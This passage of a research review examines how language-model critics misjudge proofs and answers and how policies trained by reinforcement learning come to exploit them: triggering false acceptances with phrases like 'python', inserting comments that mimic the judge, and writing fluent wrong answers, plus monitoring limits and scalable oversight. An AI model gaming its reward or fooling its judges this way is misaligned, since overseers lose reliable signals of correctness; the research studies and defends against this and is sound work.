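A critic's leniency may be partly a bias that developers can adjust. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that a small model, Qwen3-8B, often repeated a wrong calculation in its assessment instead of redoing it. They suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it started writing the assessment. To test this, they shifted its internal activations at the paragraph break before each assessment, and found that one direction made the critic stricter and the other more lenient. Pushing every assessment towards strictness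 caught more errors but also rejected more correct work. They got better results by first estimating whether a solution was correct and choosing the direction accordingly.

### Newer models and harder proofs

GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% on the step-level task when Wang and colleagues used the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5 scored the year before. With their own, more detailed prompt, it scored 83.9%, with a margin of error of about three points. They used that prompt for the other models too.

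| Critic | Flagged steps that were wrong (precision) | Wrong steps caught (recall) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.7% | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.4% | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.1% | 51.6% | 66.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 50.3% | 65.4% |

When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was usually right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told critics to leave out any objection they couldn't tie to a specific claim, which probably removed some vague but justified doubts. The same gpt-oss-120b model had caught 62% of the wrong steps with the original prompt. The prompt may also partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier result.

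In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models on 888 proofs of university-level problems. They selected proofs that one model had judged inconsistently across repeated checks, so these are harder to judge than a random sample. Experts labelled a proof invalid only if an error undermined the whole argument, so a slip in notation didn't count. The last column of the table shows how often a critic both rejected an invalid proof and gave a sound reason. Another model, given the experts' notes, judged whether the reason was sound.

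| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Opus 4.8 was about as lenient as the weak critics of 2025, although it was one of the best models in the study at writing proofs. GPT-5.5 was sometimes too strict. In 94 of the 95 cases where it rejected a valid proof, it objected to something harmless, such as a conventional omission or notation. Most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning, and about a fifth had structural problems, such as an incomplete argument.

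Experts also disagree about proofs, which limits how well any critic can score. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark the 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, higher than any of the 20 models tested. With so few solutions, small differences between models on this test mean little.

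### Thinking longer or checking more often

When Pandit and colleagues raised the critics' reasoning effort from low to high, gpt-oss-120b's step-level score rose from 61.5% to 74.6% and gpt-oss-20b's from 59.7% to 70.9%. But running gpt-oss-20b up to 16 times at low effort and taking a majority vote on each step made almost no difference. The researchers argue that a critic has to work through a proof in order, so repeated low-effort readings can't substitute for a single careful reading.

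The voting rule may also explain some missed errors. If a critic notices a subtle error in only two readings out of eight, a majority vote discards it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, instead counted a step as wrong if any of eight runs objected to it. With this rule, GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. But each extra run can add false alarms. The researchers reduced these by having the model first rewrite the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check each block separately.

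### Is checking easier than solving?

Like DeepSeek-R1 on DeltaBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble with its own work, catching a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were simply harder to find. There was some sign that Gemini favoured its own work when judging correct steps, since it accepted 93% of those in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's.

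Pandit and colleagues also used these self-checks to test whether checking a proof is easier than writing one. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was higher on nearly all problems, so they concluded that critics may not need to be as strong as the models they judge.

This comparison favours checking, because if a critic accepts every step, the share of steps it judges correctly equals the share that are correct. A critic does better than that whenever it catches more wrong steps than it wrongly rejects correct ones. Sonnet 4 could easily do this while missing most errors. The result shows only that the critics' objections were more often right than wrong.

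Kong and colleagues compared proving and checking on the same 31 problems from doctoral exams and similar sources. GPT-5.5 proved 62% of them. As a critic, it accepted 53% of the valid proofs and rejected 64% of the invalid ones for a sound reason. Checking did not appear to be easier for it than proving, though it only checked proofs on which a critic had already given conflicting verdicts.

Across the eleven models, better provers were also better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation between proving ability and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some strong provers rejected many valid proofs. With eleven models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume the best prover will be the best critic.

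### Errors by stronger models are harder to catch

How hard an answer is to judge also depends on which model wrote it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all of them. An answer was labeled correct if its final result matched the key. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often critics caught wrong answers using only questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

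In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all critics showed the same trend, in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. Another model that searched the answers for surface errors found fewer in those by stronger models.

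Two other factors may exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, and critics tend to grade models from their own family leniently. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more for strong models, because they make few real errors. A larger share of the answers marked wrong are therefore actually correct, and a good critic should accept those.

Question difficulty mainly affected how often critics accepted correct answers, and had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. Critics often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard questions they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. On the hard mathematics problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the critic's own solution.

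A stronger critic did not always help. Critics' accuracy rose steadily with their own problem-solving ability on questions of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics questions it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers used critics to filter answers from strong models, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o helped little.

This is a problem for reinforcement learning because the policy is meant to improve while the critic often stays the same. Suppose a policy gives 60 wrong answers in 100 at the start of training and 20 at the end, while the critic's catch rate falls from 68% to 17%. The critic would accept about 19 wrong answers at the start and 17 at the end, so the policy would receive almost as many undeserved rewards despite making a third as many mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy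 through training, so the real decline could be smaller. It could also be larger if the policy learns which errors its critic misses.

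## Training on critics with planted errors

When a policy trained on a real critic's verdicts performs poorly, it is hard to tell which of the critic's mistakes caused the problem. Several research groups have therefore planted the mistakes themselves. They corrupt the verdicts of a checker they trust, such as an answer key or program tests, in a known way. They then train a policy on the corrupted verdicts and measure its accuracy with the original checker.

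The simplest errors to plant are random ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, and all right answers are equally likely to be rejected. The chance of a systematic error depends on something else in the question or answer, such as the format or a particular word.

### What random errors do to the signal

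Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward the critic gives. On average, a wrong answer earns the false positive rate and a right one earns 1 minus the false negative rate. One formula covers both cases:

expected r = false positive rate + J × r*

The false positive rate is part of every answer's expected reward, so subtracting the group average in GRPO cancels it and leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

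A critic with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1 has a J of 0.7. It gives a right answer an expected reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. In a group of four with one right answer, the average expected reward is 0.375, so the right answer is 0.525 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.175 below it. With a perfect critic, these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the critic's errors shrink both to 70% of their full size.

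These are averages over many groups. In any one group the rewards are zeros and ones, and the critic may reject the right answer and accept a wrong one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also reduces the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, because the critic's errors make the rewards in this example more varied. In a large group with a quarter of the answers right, the gap shrinks to about 63% of its full size, compared with 70% without the division.

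### Slower learning or a different outcome

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow a policy down or also change where it ends up. They treated the possible answers to a question as a small set of recurring approaches, some right and some wrong, and worked out how GRPO shifts the policy between them. With one right and one wrong approach, the probability w of a wrong answer changes at the rate

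−η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the critic's rewards. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, the critic accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, and they take over.

The last two factors make learning slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the policy never finds a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce, so it learns nothing. In this model, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but the policy still ends up always right.

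Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the program tests. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
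| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The experiment can't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open what more steps would have done.

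The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues regard this as support for their theory, but their result for late training implies that false negatives do more harm. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the training time if the critic makes no false negatives, but only to the training time itself if it does. Their equation for early training fits the two runs better. When 13% of programs are right, J/σ is about 1.6 for the critic that makes only false negatives and 0.7 for the one that makes only false positives. While most programs are wrong, a critic that accepts very few programs, all of them right, gives a clearer signal than one that accepts most of the wrong ones.

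In some training setups, a critic's errors permanently limit the policy's accuracy instead of only delaying its improvement. Developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the policy then settles between its starting accuracy and perfect accuracy, and a smaller J keeps it closer to the start however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can move the policy.

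Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was still 0.4 for Llama, so the theory predicted slower learning rather than collapse.

### Flipping whole groups

Errors can also affect all the answers to a question together. Suppose that, with probability p, every reward in a group flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Each answer's distance from the group average then changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. The expected advantage is

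(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

When p is 0.2, the signal keeps 60% of its strength. The right answer in the group of four has an advantage of 1.73 four times out of five and −1.73 otherwise, which averages 1.04, or 60% of 1.73. This fraction is 1 − 2p, which equals J because both error rates are p.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with this kind of noise on 374 simple Python problems. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed, and they drew new flips each time a problem came up. On 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests, the policy trained without noise scored 0.890 late in training.

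| Groups flipped | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The paper's title is stronger than these results justify. At 20% noise the true loss could be almost three points, and the intervals account for differences between training runs but not for the choice of 90 problems. When the researchers flipped half of the groups, J was zero and the score fell by more than 50 points on average, with very large differences between runs.

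Flipping single answers lowered scores more than flipping whole groups, although J was the same. At a 10% rate, the best score during training fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with group flips, to 0.864 with flips of single answers and to 0.854 with flips of single test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, also lost more from the finer-grained flips. Most settings had only one or two runs. A plausible reason for the difference is that, with 16 answers per group, group flips leave 90% of groups intact, while flipping each answer separately leaves only 19% intact and scrambles the order of the answers in the rest.

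Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates for the two kinds of error. However, they applied the rates to whole groups in such a way that swapping them barely changes the advantages, so the results can't show which kind of error is worse.

Finally, they replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter critic and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller critic, the score peaked within 40 steps and then declined while the critic's rewards kept rising. Random errors with a fixed, positive J shouldn't produce that pattern. It looks more like the policy learned to trigger false positives, but one run per critic isn't enough to establish this.

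### Errors the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate and check any number of such sums, so the researchers always knew each policy's true accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 21% and OLMo3-7B at about 16%. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after 500 training steps.

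| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay. Even a critic that rejected every answer in English only slowed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

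The critic that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer within about 50 steps, so the answers in a group all got the same reward and the policy stopped learning. The critic that accepted answers opening with "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy opened its answers with the word and still got most of the arithmetic right, but improving further would have earned it little extra reward.

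"python" caused a collapse because the policy began to write Python code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −033.054 when the right answer is 79.637.

This collapse shows the limits of J. The critic accepted every right answer, so J could never fall below zero, and Rad and colleagues' equation therefore predicts that the policy will improve or, at worst, stay the same. But the equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here the critic always rewarded answers with "python" but rewarded other answers only if they were right, which was about one time in five at the start. The policy has to choose between code and ordinary arithmetic before it has worked out the answer, so training probably favoured code.

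Triggers that worked only some of the time did less harm. When "python" earned an undeserved reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the word. Doing the arithmetic presumably earned more reward than using the trigger once the policy was right often enough.

Egashira and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 51 three-word phrases to find out which triggers are dangerous. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and its conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect checker would give answers containing the phrase. This is positive when those answers are better than average. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

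| Phrase that triggers acceptance | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread together with correct work and led to a plateau. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage could spread or die out, depending on how common it was. "Let me verify" was rare enough that right answers, which mostly lacked it, outcompeted it. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A policy can't learn a trigger it never produces, and an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" trained normally with the same faulty critic.

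A critic's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how well the policy will perform afterward. In one test, the researchers made the near-miss critic stricter by having it accept near misses on only one side of the right value. The initial false positive rate fell, but the policy did worse, probably because it learned to skew its answers high or low.

With a perfect checker on every tenth training step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty critic then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so all the learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

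The results held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model, but the task is simple and the triggers are artificial. Systematic errors that arise naturally can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied program tests that miss some bugs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of false positives did not grow during training. The policies apparently did not learn a general way to write incorrect programs that pass the tests.

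### When accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theory of exploitable errors. They assume a critic that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and ask when the wrong ones make up a growing share, q, of the answers it accepts. Let G stand for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the group's log-probability fastest. Then q grows whenever

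(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if learning the task properly makes accepted errors less common. The second term is never negative and increases with q, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share. Errors that are already common therefore tend to become more common. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a harmful phrase died out when rare and became dominant when frequent.

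Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal whether this is happening. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong but the critic gives the same verdicts. Training runs identically in both, so no monitor can distinguish them using only the questions, answers and rewards. The proof covers only monitors with no other information about correctness. A person who knows the subject can spot errors by reading the answers, which the theory counts as an audit.

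The researchers use audits to correct the training. They find the policy change that would make the errors found in audits less likely, then remove the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The critic checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the critic accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. They had taught the model to copy the hint before training began, so the test shows that audits can reverse a known exploit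 but doesn't show that they would find a rare one.

### Errors in the answer key

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Plesner and colleagues. They planted errors in the answer key, not in the verdicts. They started with wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. Earlier work had found that training on these labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and human inspection, and removed 16.4% because they appeared to be correct.

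The same model, trained on the remaining wrong labels, scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of competition problems than a model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less harm, and 10% lowered scores by about 1.5 points.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the papers study different errors. On a question with a wrong label, the critic rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so J is negative for that question even if it is high on average. The critic also repeats the same error each time the question comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips every time. Because the wrong labels came from the policy's own mistakes, the policy produced those answers easily, and it earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels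 than on correct ones.

However, fixed errors are not always worse than random flips. With half of the labels wrong, the algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried scored 3 to 7 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. Flipping half of the groups hurt Plesner and colleagues' policy far more. When half of the labels are right, the policy still gets correct rewards on half of the questions, but when every group has an even chance of being flipped, no question's rewards favor correct answers on average.

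Random labels did the most damage, leaving the model 7 to 28 points worse than before training. Almost no answer matches a random number, so in most groups the critic accepts nothing. When one of the 16 answers in a group matches by chance, it gets the largest possible advantage, which may explain some of the harm.

Zhu and Kang also examined human errors. They found mistakes in 62% of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples. This is stronger evidence about practice than the results with planted labels, because the errors are real and the models are larger.

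### Correcting for known error rates

If a critic's errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can undo them on average. Rearranging the formula for the expected reward gives

corrected reward = (r − false positive rate) / J

For the critic with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. A right answer then has an expected reward of exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0. The correction makes rewards more variable, especially when J is small. GRPO recentres and rescales the rewards in each group, which would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply it after that step. Egashira and colleagues remark that one published correction, applied this way, is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

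A variant needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second critic. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted errors depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang gave this variant the true error rates for their wrong labels, but it brought no consistent improvement. Developers can't tell from an average rate which questions have the wrong label. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can trigger.

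### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards have a J of zero, so a policy should learn nothing from them on average. Yet Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

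Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. They argued that it favours whatever the policy already tends to do, and that Qwen's tendency to reason in code happens to work well on these problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The paper also notes that a mismatch in the prompt format probably made Qwen's accuracy before training look too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

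*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the problems used in its training runs were not in Qwen's training data, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. It also argues that random rewards harm strong models less because these models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

The newest evidence suggests that none of these explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, and in OLMo. They also compared two versions of an OLMo model, saved shortly before and after its developers switched to more specialized training data. Both versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, so both had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident. The later version still gained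 more, with increases of 13.7 points versus 2.9 on one set of answers and 4.5 versus 0.6 on the other. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities a model already has but rarely uses.

The average gains are much smaller than the largest ones. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the 16 runs in that condition gained only 4.5 points on average. Random rewards push each run in an arbitrary direction, and a few of these happen to help.

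The dispute makes it harder to judge critics by the policies they train. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. If such a policy scores higher on an old benchmark after training, the critic's verdicts may have contributed little to the gain, unless a control run with random rewards improves much less.

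## Training small models against fixed AI judges

Nobody knows in advance which mistakes a real critic will make, or which of those mistakes a policy will learn to trigger. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied this by training small policies against ordinary language models whose verdicts had not been deliberately corrupted.

### Twelve policy–critic pairs

The two policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first fine-tuned them on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and then trained them with GRPO on other GSM8K problems for at least 150 steps. The critics were eight openly available chat models, which stayed fixed throughout. They saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and had to judge whether the final answer was correct without reasoning first. The reward rose with the critic's probability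 of answering "Yes" rather than "No".

Wang used the answer key to measure each policy's true accuracy on 200 test problems. Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of them and the larger one 61%. To compare the critics fairly, Wang set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers at the start. The table gives averages over two to four runs.

| Policy | Critic | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Test accuracy at step 150 |
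|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 61% |
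| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 46.5% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 53.9% | 91% | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 43% |

Average test accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting point in any policy-critic pair, but the critics accepted a growing share of the policies' test answers. With the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 3B critic, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

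At these thresholds, J started between 0.25 and 0.64. If the critics' errors had been random, like many of the planted ones, a positive J should have let the policies improve, if slowly. But the false positive rates climbed. In four pairs they reached 98% or more, so J was at most 0.02 by then and the critic's verdict carried almost no information.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true reward. On 500 test problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy's gain of 0.022 could have been chance (−0.015 to 0.059), so the critics did not cause its failure to improve. The weaker critics probably did cause its steep declines, since its accuracy stayed near 33% with the true reward.

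The evidence against the critics is modest even for the larger policy. After 50 steps, its accuracy had risen by 0.035 under the Qwen2.5 3B critic and by 0.026 under the true reward, with wide intervals for both. A difference appeared only later, and only two runs used the true reward.

### Why training accuracy rose at first

In 11 of the 12 pairs, the policy's answers became more accurate for a while during training. With the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 3B critic, accuracy rose from 24% to 39%. Judged by this increase alone, the policy would have seemed to be learning mathematics.

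The difference arises because the policy picks tokens differently in training and on the test problems. During training, it samples each token according to its probabilities, so that its answers vary. On the test problems, it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose a policy gives the right result of a sum with probability 60% and various wrong results otherwise. Its greedy answer is always right, but only 60% of its sampled answers are. If training raises the probability to 95%, the sampled answers improve a great deal, but the greedy answer stays the same because it was already right.

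Wang tested this explanation by giving the policies the same test problems with both random sampling and greedy decoding. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B critic, the smaller policy had gained 13 points with random sampling and 0.4 with greedy decoding, while the larger policy had gained 23 and 3.5 points. Training with the true reward produced the same sharpening early on, so sharpening isn't a sign that a policy is exploiting its critic.

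Sharpening does not explain all of the rise. On problems the larger policy got wrong with greedy decoding, the share of its sampled answers that were correct rose from 12% to 22%. Wang checked only the models saved at step 50, although some pairs reached their highest training accuracy much later.

### Wrong answers that read well

One problem was to find how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5 7B, the best critic in the study, gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

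Most of the accepted errors were similarly ordinary. An AI agent sorted 220 accepted wrong answers by their first mistake, which was a faulty plan (such as a missing step) in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The policies didn't pad their answers to get them accepted. With the Qwen2.5 3B critic, accepted wrong answers averaged 124 tokens and rejected ones 146. Before training, the policies already wrote fluent wrong solutions and the critics accepted some of them, so the policies could raise their reward without discovering anything new.

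Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when a model judged its own answers. Over two rounds of training, the acceptance rate on GSM8K rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed reasoning. Zhou shows why low accuracy matters:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate

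The difference between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the maximum is 80 points, and the model reached 74. When the model could reason, it solved 84% of a similar set of problems, and the difference after training was only about 9 points.

Critics not used in the training also missed the errors. A Gemma critic accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the training and 92% afterwards. Wang found a weaker effect, with errors that the policies had learned against the Qwen2.5 1.5B critic hardly raising a Llama critic's false positive rate.

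The false positive rate of Zhou's critic fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the critic had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A prompt that just told it to redo the calculation left the rate at 71.9%. Zhou proves that if a critic reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on the same problems, which was about 7% here. On problems that a critic usually gets wrong, this guarantee is weak, and the critic would also reject many right answers.

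### The critic's quality or its lead over the policy

Wang mainly asked why policies exploit some critics sooner and more thoroughly than others. One possible explanation, which Wang calls the gap account, is how far the critic is ahead of the policy. The other is the critic's own quality. The answer affects whether today's critics can be used to train stronger models. If the gap is decisive, every fixed critic becomes unsafe once policies catch up with it, but if quality is, a good enough critic might remain usable.

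Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, support the gap account, writing that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed critic. The critic could solve about 67% of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when trained on the true reward, and then fell while the critic's rewards kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments written to look like the critic's own, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them.

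When the researchers weakened the critic by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. The two accounts both predict this result, because weakening a critic lowers both its quality and its lead over the policy.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the gap account a mathematical form. They borrow the Elo ratings of chess and have language models play games in which one side oversees the other. The overseer's chance of winning is

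p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − S) / 400))

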